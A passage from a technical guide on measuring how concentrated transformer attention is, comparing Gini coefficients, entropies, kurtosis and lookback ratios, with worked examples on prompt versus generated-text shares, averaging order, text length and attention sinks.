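A's curve is lower, and so further from the diagonal, until the curves cross just before 0.8, after which B's is lower. A is more unequal at the bottom of the distribution and B at the top, and the measures differ in how much weight they give each region. The top-$k$ share is larger for B up to $k = 20$ and for A from $k = 21$ until both reach 1.

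Shannon entropy doesn't always side with the measures that depend on the top. Here is a case with four tokens:

| Attention weights | Gini coefficient | Shannon entropy | Order-2 entropy | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

The Gini coefficient and Shannon entropy both rank the even split between two tokens as more concentrated than the distribution with 0.7 on one token. Order-2 entropy and the largest weight give the opposite ranking. The Lorenz curves cross here too, and the ranking by Rényi entropy flips at an order of about 1.8. Choosing order 2 over order 1 (Shannon entropy) can therefore change which distribution counts as more concentrated, even though both measures are called entropy.

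As with the income lists, if two heads attend over the same number of tokens, these measures can rank them in opposite orders only if their Lorenz curves cross.

### What recent studies chose

Buratti and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient because it has a fixed range. Entropy divided by $\ln n$ has a fixed range too. *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026), which studies image models, uses Rényi entropy to control how much peaks in attention affect the measure. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes order-2 entropy for each head to predict whether an answer is right.

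*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tests two rules for choosing one of a model's layers, taking either the layer with the highest attention entropy or the one with the lowest. Both are plausible because high entropy could mean that the layer takes in a broad range of text and low entropy could mean that it relies on specific evidence, but an entropy value doesn't show which interpretation is right.

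Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, found that models with similar entropy can perform differently. They trained small models with heads of different widths and tested them on finding information in long texts. Models with 512-dimensional heads scored 41.2 on average and those with 256-dimensional heads 35.5, yet their mean entropies were similar. Each width had three runs, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 3.6 points, so the gap in scores is uncertain. Tokui and colleagues also point out that low entropy doesn't show whether the attended tokens are relevant.

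Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. They selected two grid puzzles that each of three models solved after training on large grids but failed after training on small ones. For one model, a version of Qwen3, the entropy curves after the two kinds of training were nearly identical. For another, an encoder-decoder model, entropy stayed between 4.6 and 6.3 nats (about 100 to 540 effective tokens) through much of the network after small-grid training, but fell to about 1 nat (fewer than three effective tokens) in the final layers after large-grid training. The Qwen3 result shows that a model can go from failure to success with almost no change in entropy, but two puzzles chosen for their contrasting outcomes can't show how often entropy and success go together.

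Entropy also varies with the text a head is processing. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use entropy to decide how much computation each head needs on long texts. They call a head rigid if its entropy never exceeds 0.00001 nats, which requires one position to have more than 99.9999% of the weight. The same head could be rigid on one text and not on another. Their threshold doesn't apply to ordinary attention weights, because they compute entropy from a summary of each text segment rather than from the full attention matrix, and their published procedure doesn't divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Leaving out that division would make the distributions look sharper.

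### One finding that held and one that flipped

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked whether their results depended on which version of entropy they used. They studied reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model writes answers to maths problems and a program rewards the correct ones. For each token in an answer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads in one middle layer and divided the entropy of the result by $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens available to attend to at that point. They called the 20% of tokens with the lowest values in each answer "anchors" and the 20% with the highest "explorers".

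Qwen3-8B scored 34.4 on average across four maths tests after training on all tokens and 31.7 after training on anchor tokens alone. Training on explorer tokens alone failed in five of eight runs, often with answers shrinking to almost nothing.

Attention entropy differs from next-word entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next word. Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between the two was only −0.19. Words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" tended to appear where next-word entropy was high but attention was concentrated.

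Li and colleagues then regrouped the tokens using other versions of entropy. They compared the groups by how many positions made up a given share of attention and by how far back the tokens attended.

| Version of entropy | Group that needs fewer positions | Group that attends further back |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by $\ln N$ | Anchors | Anchors, slightly |
| Undivided | Anchors | Explorers, by a wide margin |
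| Undivided, first 512 tokens of the answer only | Anchors | Explorers, by much less |
| Undivided, 256 largest weights only, rescaled | Anchors | Little difference |

The finding about the number of positions held throughout, but it is almost true by construction, since tokens chosen for low entropy nearly always need few positions. The finding about distance is more informative because it reversed. Undivided entropy can reach higher values as the text grows, so its highest values tend to come late in an answer, where more distant text is available. Anyone who had used only undivided entropy could have concluded that spread-out attention is long-range attention. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) avoids this mistake in image models by measuring distance separately, because a head can spread its weight over many positions that are all nearby.

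The training experiments grouped tokens by the divided version, so they don't show whether groups based on another version would affect training in the same way. Averaging over heads before computing entropy can also hide concentration, as it can with the Gini coefficient. According to *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, averaging first always overstates entropy or leaves it unchanged. Some explorers may therefore be tokens for which several sharply focused heads attend to different places.

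### Kurtosis and the sentences a model returns to

All the measures so far describe one distribution at one step. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether some heads keep returning to the same few sentences throughout a long answer. It analyses 20 maths solutions, averaging 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its steps before answering.

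For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then computed how much attention each sentence received, on average, from sentences at least four places later. This gives one score per sentence. To measure how uneven the scores were, they used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2\right)^2} ,$$

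where $s_i$ is the score of sentence $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the mean score. If one sentence out of 100 stands out and the rest are equal, the kurtosis is 98. If 30 stand out equally, it is 1.8. A head that focuses on a different sentence at every step gets a low value, because its focus averages out.

Unlike entropy and the Gini coefficient, kurtosis ignores how high a peak is. If 99 of 100 sentences get equal attention, the kurtosis is 98 whether the remaining sentence gets twice as much as each of them or a thousand times as much. In real data the other sentences also vary, so a small peak would stand out less clearly. Hurley and Rickard noted another problem with a version of kurtosis that doesn't subtract the mean, which hardly changes until a distribution is already very concentrated and then rises steeply.

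Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads". Heads' kurtosis values on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their values on the other half, so a head's tendency to concentrate its attention is fairly stable across problems. The top 16 heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this overlap isn't specific to receiver heads. The sentences receiver heads attended to most were mostly about planning, expressing doubt or checking earlier work, rather than calculation.

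To test whether those sentences mattered, Bogdan and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer from each sentence onward 100 times and measured how much later sentences changed. This effect correlated only weakly with attention from receiver heads, at 0.22. Switching off the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, out of 1,920, reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). With 256 heads switched off, the two conditions were close, at 49% and 53%. Receiver heads thus seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the model doesn't depend on a small set of them.

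In the reasoning model, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through these heads as in its base model. There was no such difference for a Llama-based reasoning model. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position in the answer affects its score. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) has since used the same method to find influential sentences in a 7-billion-parameter model. Ranking the heads by the Gini coefficient or entropy of the same sentence scores would be an easy way to check whether the set of receiver heads depends on using kurtosis.

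### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What fraction of the available tokens does the head use? | Gini coefficient, or effective number divided by $n$ | Shows more concentration whenever ignored tokens join the text |
| How many tokens does the head use? | Effective number from Shannon entropy | Many tiny weights can add up |
| Does one token dominate? | Largest weight or order-2 entropy | Barely reflects how the rest is spread |
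| How much attention would remain if only $k$ tokens stayed? | Top-$k$ share | Depends on $k$ |
| Does the head keep returning to the same passages? | Kurtosis of the attention each passage receives | Ignores the height of the peak |

A claim that attention "became more concentrated" doesn't specify which part of the distribution changed, so it should hold under measures that depend on different parts, such as the Gini coefficient, Shannon entropy and the largest weight. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) similarly reports entropy, top-$k$ share and the Gini coefficient together, though for a different kind of score. If the measures disagree, the Lorenz curves show whether the change happened among the few most attended tokens or in the long tail, and the claim can be narrowed to that part.

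Agreement between measures is not independent evidence, because they all summarise the same weights. Problems such as averaging over heads too early or including an attention sink affect every measure.

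## Measuring the prompt and the generated text separately

The measures so far treat all available tokens alike. To find out how a head divides its attention between the prompt and the generated text, researchers split the tokens into groups and measure each group's attention share and concentration. The attention share is the sum of the attention weights on the group's tokens, and the concentration is how unevenly that share is spread among them.

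### Two numbers for each group

Let $P$ be the set of prompt tokens, $n_P$ their number, and $\alpha_j$ the weight that one head gives to token $j$ at one step. The prompt's attention share and the Gini coefficient within the prompt are

$$S_P = \sum_{j \in P} \alpha_j , \qquad G_P = \frac{\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in P} |\alpha_i - \alpha_j|}{2\, n_P\, S_P} .$$

The same formulas applied to the generated tokens give $S_G$ and $G_G$. Every available token belongs to one of the two groups, so $S_P + S_G = 1$.

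The weights inside the prompt sum to $S_P$ rather than to 1. This makes no difference to the Gini coefficient, which meets the Scaling criterion. The entropy formula, however, assumes weights that sum to 1, so each weight has to be divided by the group's share first:

$$H_P = -\sum_{j \in P} \frac{\alpha_j}{S_P} \ln \frac{\alpha_j}{S_P} .$$

### One step with ten tokens

Suppose a model has a prompt of six tokens and has written four more. To choose the fifth generated token, one head gives these weights:

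| Group | Attention weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Generated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.35 |

The query comes from the fourth generated token, so the last weight, 0.15, is the weight that this token gives to itself.

For the Gini coefficient within the prompt, the sum of rank times weight is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 3.00 = 3.56. The sorted formula then gives 2 × 3.56 / (6 × 0.65) − 7/6 = 0.659. The same method gives the other values.

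| Measure | All ten tokens | Prompt | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.572 | 0.659 | 0.250 |
| Entropy after rescaling (nats) | 1.66 | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| Effective number of tokens | 5.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The head gives about two thirds of its attention to the prompt, mostly to a single token, and spreads the rest fairly evenly over the generated text. A reader could not infer any of this from the overall coefficient of 0.572.

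Suppose that, much later, all six prompt weights have fallen to a tenth of these values. The prompt's share is now 0.065, but its Gini coefficient is still 0.659. Its entropy is also still 0.87 nats with rescaling, but without rescaling the sum falls from 0.85 to 0.23. Since low entropy normally means high concentration, a researcher who forgot to rescale would conclude that attention within the prompt had become more concentrated, when only the prompt's share had changed.

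Entropy has an advantage here, because the overall value splits exactly into parts:

$$H = -S_P \ln S_P - S_G \ln S_G + S_P H_P + S_G H_G .$$

In the example, the split between the groups contributes 0.65 nats to the entropy, the spread within the prompt 0.57 and the spread within the generated text 0.45. We can therefore trace a change in overall entropy to a change in the groups' shares or to a change within one group. The overall Gini coefficient can't be calculated from the shares and within-group coefficients alone, because it also depends on how the two groups' weights interleave when sorted together.

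The coefficient also depends on group size. Because of the ceiling of $1 - 1/n$, the generated text always scores 0 when it has one token and at most 0.5 when it has two, so its coefficient can rise early in an answer just because there are more tokens. The prompt has a fixed length, so its coefficient is comparable from step to step. To compare the two groups, a researcher can divide each coefficient by its ceiling, as *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* does for whole rows. In the example, this gives 0.79 for the prompt and 0.33 for the generated text.

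### Attention per token

A long prompt can have a large share simply because it has many tokens. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the average weight per token instead. Their lookback ratio for one head at one step is

$$LR = \frac{S_P / n_P}{S_P / n_P + S_G / n_G} ,$$

where $n_G$ is the number of tokens generated so far. In the example, the average is 0.108 per prompt token and 0.0875 per generated token, so the ratio is 0.55. If a head gave all tokens the same weight, the ratio would be 0.5 regardless of the lengths.

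The lookback ratio and the attention share can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a head attends mostly to the prompt. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a 1,000-token prompt and the rest to 10 generated tokens, the average attention per token is 0.0009 for the prompt and 0.01 for the generated text. The average generated token therefore gets about eleven times as much attention as the average prompt token, and the lookback ratio is only 0.08. The claim that a model "mostly attends to the prompt" is ambiguous unless it specifies total attention or average attention per token.

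The formula is also undefined at the first generated token, because there is no generated text to average over. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) sets that average to 0, which makes the ratio exactly 1 for every head. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a span of text, so under this convention, including the first token automatically raises the span's average.

The name of a statistic doesn't reliably show which quantity a study uses. The "visual lookback score" in *LookBack* (2026) is the attention share of the image tokens, with no adjustment for their number. Its formula divides by the total attention on all available tokens, which is always 1. The "attention ratio" in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is also a share.

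Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, study how much attention models give to constraints in a prompt, such as a required length. They count tokens instead of adding up their weights. For each head, they find the smallest set of tokens that together receive at least 50% of the attention, then divide the constraint tokens' share of that set by their share of all available tokens. A score above 1 means that constraint tokens are over-represented among the most attended tokens.

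A small shift in attention can make this score jump for a single head. In the ten-token example, the set contains only the prompt token with 0.50, so the prompt's score is 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. If 0.01 moves from that token to another prompt token, the set also includes the generated token with 0.15, and the score drops to 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, even though the prompt's share is still 0.65. Averaging over many heads, as Qi and colleagues do, smooths out such jumps.

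A share can also cover just two parts of the text. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) divides attention to a random walk through a graph by the sum of attention to the walk and to the instructions. This excludes attention to anything else, which helps when comparing prompts with and without 16 worked examples. However, the result doesn't show how much total attention the two parts get. In the ten-token example, if we compare the two prompt tokens that have weights of 0.05 with the three that have the smallest weights, the first two get two thirds of the attention, but all five have a combined weight of only 0.15.

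### A share can rise because another group shrinks

Shares must sum to 1, so an increase in one group's share doesn't show that it gained attention relative to every other group. For example, Lin and colleagues trained a driving model on examples, half with the reasoning written before the decision and half with the decision first. They then ran the same model in both orders and measured its attention while it produced navigation decisions. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

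| Order of output | Image | Prompt text | Generated text | Image as a fraction of image and prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 21.5% | 33.0% | 45.5% | 39.5% |
| Decision first | 29.1% | 47.2% | 23.7% | 38.2% |

When the model gives its decision before its reasoning, it has less generated text to attend to. The image's share of attention rises by 7.6 percentage points, but the prompt text's share rises by more, and the image's fraction of their combined share falls slightly. Lin and colleagues describe this as attention shifting back to the image. A separate test, in which they replaced the image with a black frame, indicates that a decision given first does depend more on the image, though the attention shares alone don't show this.

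### The order of averaging

Researchers usually average over heads, steps and texts to get a single figure. An attention share is a sum of weights, so averaging the heads' weights and then adding up those on the prompt gives the same result as averaging the heads' prompt shares.

The order does matter for the Gini coefficient. Suppose two heads can attend to four tokens, and each puts all its weight on a different token. Each head has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, the maximum for four tokens, so the average is 0.75. Averaging the weights first gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which has a coefficient of 0.5.

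The Gini coefficient of an averaged distribution can never exceed the average of the separate coefficients. For two distributions $a$ and $b$ over the same $n$ tokens, the triangle inequality gives, for every pair of tokens,

$$\left| \frac{a_i + b_i}{2} - \frac{a_j + b_j}{2} \right| \le \frac{|a_i - a_j| + |b_i - b_j|}{2} .$$

Summing over all pairs and dividing by $2n$ turns the left side into the Gini coefficient of the averaged attention and the right side into the mean of the heads' Gini coefficients. The argument works for any number of heads. The two sides are equal only if no two heads rank a pair of tokens in opposite orders, so the gap reflects how much their rankings conflict.

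This proof requires each distribution to have the same total, which is no longer true within a group. Suppose head A gives two prompt tokens the weights 0.80 and 0, and head B gives them 0.10 and 0.10. The coefficients within the prompt are 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The averaged weights are 0.45 and 0.05, which have a higher coefficient of 0.40. Head A has more influence on the averaged weights because it gives the prompt four times as much attention. Dividing each head's prompt weights by its prompt share before averaging removes this effect. This rescaling is unnecessary when the Gini coefficient is computed separately for each head.

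Averaging the attention distributions before computing entropy gives a value at least as high as averaging their separate entropies. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* notes that the average of the separate entropies is a conditional entropy, the uncertainty about which token gets attention when the query is known. Likewise, averaging the entropies of separate heads gives the uncertainty when the head is known. The entropy of the averaged distribution is the uncertainty when the head is unknown, so the difference is the information that knowing the head provides about which token gets attention. For the two heads fixed on different tokens, the difference is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

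Ratios also depend on whether they are computed before or after averaging. If one head gives two parts of a prompt weights of 0.08 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.70, the first part's fractions of the combined weight are 0.80 and 0.125, which average 0.46. Averaging the weights first gives 0.09 and 0.36, and a fraction of 0.20. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* specifies that it computes the fraction for each head and input before averaging.

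Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, examine what happens when a prompt tells a model to check the image carefully. They report entropy and attention shares for each layer "averaged over heads". Their text suggests that they computed each head's entropy and then averaged, but their formula has a single set of weights per layer, which suggests that they averaged the weights first. The order affects the entropies but not the shares. If they averaged the weights first, a fall in entropy could mean only that the heads had begun to attend to the same tokens.

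### Several steps in one list

Some studies put the weights from several steps into one list and compute a single Gini coefficient. This mixes unevenness within each step with changes in the prompt's share of attention between steps. Suppose a prompt has two tokens that each get a weight of 0.4 at one step and 0.1 at a later step. The coefficient within the prompt is 0 at both steps. The combined list 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 has a coefficient of 0.30, which comes entirely from the fall in the prompt's share from 0.8 to 0.2.

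Whenever attention within the prompt is even at every step, the combined list has the same Gini coefficient as the shares. This follows from the Cloning criterion, because the list then contains each step's value once for every prompt token. For example, the shares 0.8 and 0.2 have a coefficient of 0.30, and so does the combined list.

*MAGIC*, which uses Gini coefficients to detect errors in answers about medical images, builds two lists of attention weights for each head. One has the weights from every generated token to every token of the question, and the other has the weights from every generated token to every image token. If attention to the question falls as an answer gets longer, the question list can have a higher Gini coefficient for a long answer than for a short one, even though the head is no more selective at any step. *MAGIC* calls this list "text" attention, but the list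 leaves out attention to the text the model has already generated.

Combining steps can also raise the coefficient for the generated text without any change in how the model attends. The generated text's part of the attention matrix is triangular, and a combined list may include the zeros from the causal mask, which raise the coefficient as in the "Cats chase mice" example. The prompt's part has no masked entries, because every generated token can attend to the whole prompt.

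### Which layers and heads to include

Published measurements differ widely in this choice.

| Study | Layers and heads |
|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | All heads, kept separate |
| *LookBack*; Lin and colleagues | Average over all layers and heads |
| Qi and colleagues | Average over the heads of the last four layers |
| Huang and colleagues | One value per layer |
| *MAGIC* | All heads of one model and only the full-attention layers of the other, kept separate |

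Huang and colleagues found that attention shares varied widely by layer. On 500 questions, when the prompt included an instruction to check the image, instruction tokens received 60% of the attention in layer 1, 15% in layer 23 and 28% in layer 31. Compared with the original prompt, the image's share fell by 17 percentage points in layer 1 but by only 0.2 points in layer 23, so measuring layer 23 alone would have shown almost no change.

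In some models, certain layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens. Once the generated text fills the window, the prompt's share in those layers must be zero. Suppose 25 of a model's 30 layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, and the prompt's share is 0.6 in every layer at the start of the answer. After 1,024 generated tokens, the share is 0 in those 25 layers, so the average over all layers falls to 0.1 even if the share stays at 0.6 in the other five. The concentration within the prompt also becomes undefined in the windowed layers, because its formula divides by the prompt's share. For MedGemma, one of its two models, *MAGIC* avoids both problems by using only the layers that can attend to the full text.

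Keeping heads separate preserves the most detail, but a finding about head 13 of layer 30 in one model, for example, can't be assumed to hold for the same-numbered head in another. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models wrote that a restaurant was open from Monday to Sunday, although it was closed on Mondays. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of heads in the same position in the two models had a correlation of 0.04. Across 104 words that both models got wrong, the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

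Averages over all heads, by contrast, can be very similar across models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measures how much attention each token of a document receives, averaged over heads and later positions and weighted by the size of what each head passes on. It compares 67 models on 850 documents after removing the general effect of position. Each model's ranking of a document's tokens correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models for that document, but at only 0.02 with the consensus for a different document. An average over heads may therefore depend more on the text than on the particular model.

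Maiorca and colleagues also summed each head's weighted attention over all tokens and found that the resulting profile was stable within a model but differed between models. The profile reflects the size of what the heads pass on, not where they attend. Without the weighting, every head would have the same total, because its attention weights always sum to 1.

### A procedure

The following steps keep share and concentration apart, and note what a study needs to disclose for others to reproduce its figures.

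1. Assign every token to a group. State where system messages, formatting markers and images belong, and whether the first token of the text is included, since removing it can change every result. In six models that Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested, the system part of the prompt was a 24-token message in two and a marker of 2 to 4 tokens in the other four.
2. For each generated token, take the attention distribution of the token just before it. Record the number of tokens in each group at that step.
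3. List the layers and heads. Leave out layers without a softmax distribution over tokens, and report layers with a limited window separately, along with the window's length.
4. Compute each group's attention share for every head and step. If the study uses a lookback ratio or another adjusted share, give the formula and the value used when a group is empty.
5. Compute the concentration within each group, again for every head and step. Say whether the Gini coefficient is divided by its ceiling. For entropy, rescale the weights to sum to 1 and say whether the result is divided by $\ln n$. Leave out groups with no attention or only one token, and report how many cases this removes.
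6. Average only after computing the statistics, and state the order in which heads, layers, steps and texts are combined. Show the values by layer as well as the overall average.
7. Keep the steps separate, or average their coefficients. If all steps go into one list, say so, and report how the share changes over the same steps.
8. Report each concentration value together with the group's share and size. A coefficient of 0.659 within the prompt means something different when the prompt has 65% of the attention than when it has 6.5%.

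## How text length and attention sinks change the numbers

Attention statistics can change a lot as a model generates an answer, even if each head keeps treating every token in the same way. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among more tokens as the text grows. In most models, one token, usually the first, also receives a large part of that total, whatever the text is about.

### The prompt's share under even attention

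If a head spreads its attention evenly over $P$ prompt tokens and $t$ generated tokens, the prompt's share is $P/(P+t)$. For a prompt of 200 tokens, that is 0.50 after 200 generated tokens and 0.20 after 800. This dilution comes only from the number of tokens, so a measured share of 0.20 after 800 tokens is not evidence that the head gives prompt tokens less attention than generated ones.

A simple correction divides the observed share by the share under even attention:

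$$R = \frac{S_P}{P/(P+t)} .$$

A value of 1 means the average prompt token gets as much attention as the average token overall. If the prompt's observed share falls from 0.60 after 200 tokens to 0.30 after 800, $R$ still rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

The correction doesn't remove every effect of length. The table shows a head that always gives each prompt token three times the weight of each generated token.

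| Generated tokens | Share under even attention | Observed share | $R$ | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 800 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2.14 | 0.75 |

$R$ nearly doubles even though the head's preference never changes. A share can't exceed 1, so $R$ can't exceed $(P+t)/P$, which is 1.25 after 50 tokens. As the text grows, $R$ approaches 3, the true preference. The lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues compares the prompt directly with the generated text, so it stays at 0.75. It is better for following one head through an answer, while $R$ is easier to explain at a single step.

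Both corrections assume that a token's position doesn't affect how much attention it receives. If a head attends more to recent tokens, its attention to the prompt will fall below the baseline as the prompt gets further away, even if the prompt's content has no effect. One can check for this by measuring the share of attention that goes to the first 200 tokens of ordinary documents, which have no boundary between prompt and answer. The baseline also assumes that the head can attend to every token, which isn't true in layers with a limited attention window.

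### The same head at 100 and 1,000 tokens

Length affects measures of concentration too, but in different ways. The table compares two heads as the text grows from 100 to 1,000 tokens. The first always attends evenly to the same 20 tokens, and the second to a fifth of the available tokens.

| Measure | Same 20 tokens, $n$ = 100 | Same 20 tokens, $n$ = 1,000 | A fifth of tokens, $n$ = 100 | A fifth of tokens, $n$ = 1,000 |
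|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Entropy (nats) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| Entropy divided by $\ln n$ | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Largest weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The Gini coefficient rises for the first head and stays the same for the second, as the Babies and Cloning criteria imply. Entropy stays the same for the first head and rises for the second. Dividing the Gini coefficient by its maximum barely corrects for text length, since that maximum is already 0.99 at 100 tokens.

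As the text gets longer, normalised entropy falls for the head with 20 fixed tokens and rises for the other head. Li and colleagues divide entropy by $\ln n$ to offset its growth with length, which works exactly for a head that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens. But the entropy of the head with 20 fixed tokens doesn't change with length, so the division creates a downward trend.

Which of the two patterns is more realistic depends on the new tokens' attention scores. If these resemble the scores of the existing tokens, a head keeps using about the same fraction of the text, and entropy grows with the logarithm of the length. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters on 96-token sequences and tested them on longer ones. In the model with ordinary attention,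 average entropy rose by 2.13 nats, from 1.63 at 96 tokens to 3.76 at 768. The extra tokens alone would produce a rise of about $\ln 8 = 2.08$, since the text is eight times as long, so the higher entropy does not by itself show that the model lost its focus.

### Why softmax must spread out eventually

A head can keep its attention on the same 20 tokens only if new tokens score far enough below them. If its scores always lie between two fixed bounds, it can't do this indefinitely. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every softmax weight must then shrink towards zero as tokens are added.

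The proof is short. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. A token's exponential is at most $e^{\delta}$ times that of any other token, so with $n$ tokens each weight $w$ satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le w \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n} .$$

The harder step is to show that a real transformer's scores have such bounds. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its starting vectors come from a finite set. Feed-forward networks are continuous, so they map bounded sets to bounded sets. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which can't lie outside their range. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits however long the text is, and so do their dot products.

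This result also means that a fixed number of prompt tokens must lose almost all attention as the text grows, in any softmax head that can attend to the whole text. How soon this happens depends on $\delta$, the gap between the head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this gap in each head of two of Google's Gemma models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the gap averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 5.82 and reached a maximum of 32.74.

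At the average gap of 5.69, one token out of 4,000 can have at most 7% of the weight, but at a gap of 14.78 it could hold half the weight against 2.6 million others. The limit is looser for a 200-token prompt, which even at the average gap could in principle keep half the attention until the model had written about 59,000 tokens. So the theorem determines what happens in the very long run, but it can't explain a fall in the prompt's share over a few hundred tokens, which must come from the scores the tokens actually get.

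In practice, attention can spread out much sooner than the bounds require. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item at the sizes it had trained on, but its attention spread out as the researchers kept doubling the number of items. When Gemma 2B had to find the maximum of a list, the entropy of its first-layer heads rose with the list's length.

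Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls the same effect "attention fading". Adding tokens increases the denominator of a token's softmax weight but leaves the numerator unchanged. If one token scores 3 and all others score −2, its weight is 0.60 among 100 tokens, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.015 among 10,000.

Nakanishi's remedy multiplies all scores by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns. With $s = 0.43$, the same token has a weight above 0.99 at all three lengths. As $n$ grows, the top token's weight approaches 1 if it leads the runner-up by more than $1/s$, and approaches 0 if all the scores lie within $1/s$ of each other. Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a 162-million-parameter model learn a separate multiplier for every context length. The learned values followed a logarithmic curve. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a transformer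 for tabular data, also uses length-dependent scaling to counter fading. In models with such scaling, the same gap in scores gives different weights at different lengths, so their length curves aren't comparable with those of ordinary models.

### A single token with most of the attention

Attention sinks distort the statistics even more than length does. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who surveyed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, stress that high attention alone doesn't make a token a sink, since some tokens draw a lot of attention because they matter.

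Su and colleagues describe one method for identifying tokens that receive high attention. It adds up the attention each token receives from all positions and flags tokens whose total exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. In a text of $L$ tokens, the average total is 1 and no total can exceed $L$, so with a factor of 1,000 the method can never flag a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

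Sinks are very common. According to Su and colleagues, the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2025), Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks in every family of text-generating models they examined, including in small models, and even when the input was random tokens. The sinks form during pre-training, before a model learns to follow instructions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the first token's average share of attention as 0.708 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.632 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

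The first token is almost always part of the prompt, so its weight counts towards the prompt's share. Suppose the first of 200 prompt tokens always gets 0.50 of the attention and all other tokens share the rest equally. The prompt's share is 0.75 after 200 generated tokens and 0.60 after 800, so $R$ doubles from 1.5 to 3.0. The first token alone causes this increase, which could be mistaken for a growing preference for the prompt. Excluding the first token, $R$ is 1 at both points.

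A sink's own share of attention also tends to fall in longer texts. In the small models of Rizwan and colleagues, it fell from 0.316 at 96 tokens to 0.126 at 768. They call the fall mostly arithmetic and compare each share with an even share, which they calculate as one divided by the text length. The sink's share is 30 times the even share at 96 tokens and 97 times at 768. But their averages include positions early in the text, where few tokens are available and an even share is much larger. Averaged the same way, even attention would give the first token 0.044 at 96 tokens and 0.008 at 768, so the measured shares are only about 7 and 16 times as large. The ratio still rises, but it would also rise under a fixed preference, as $R$ does in the earlier table.

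### Why sinks form

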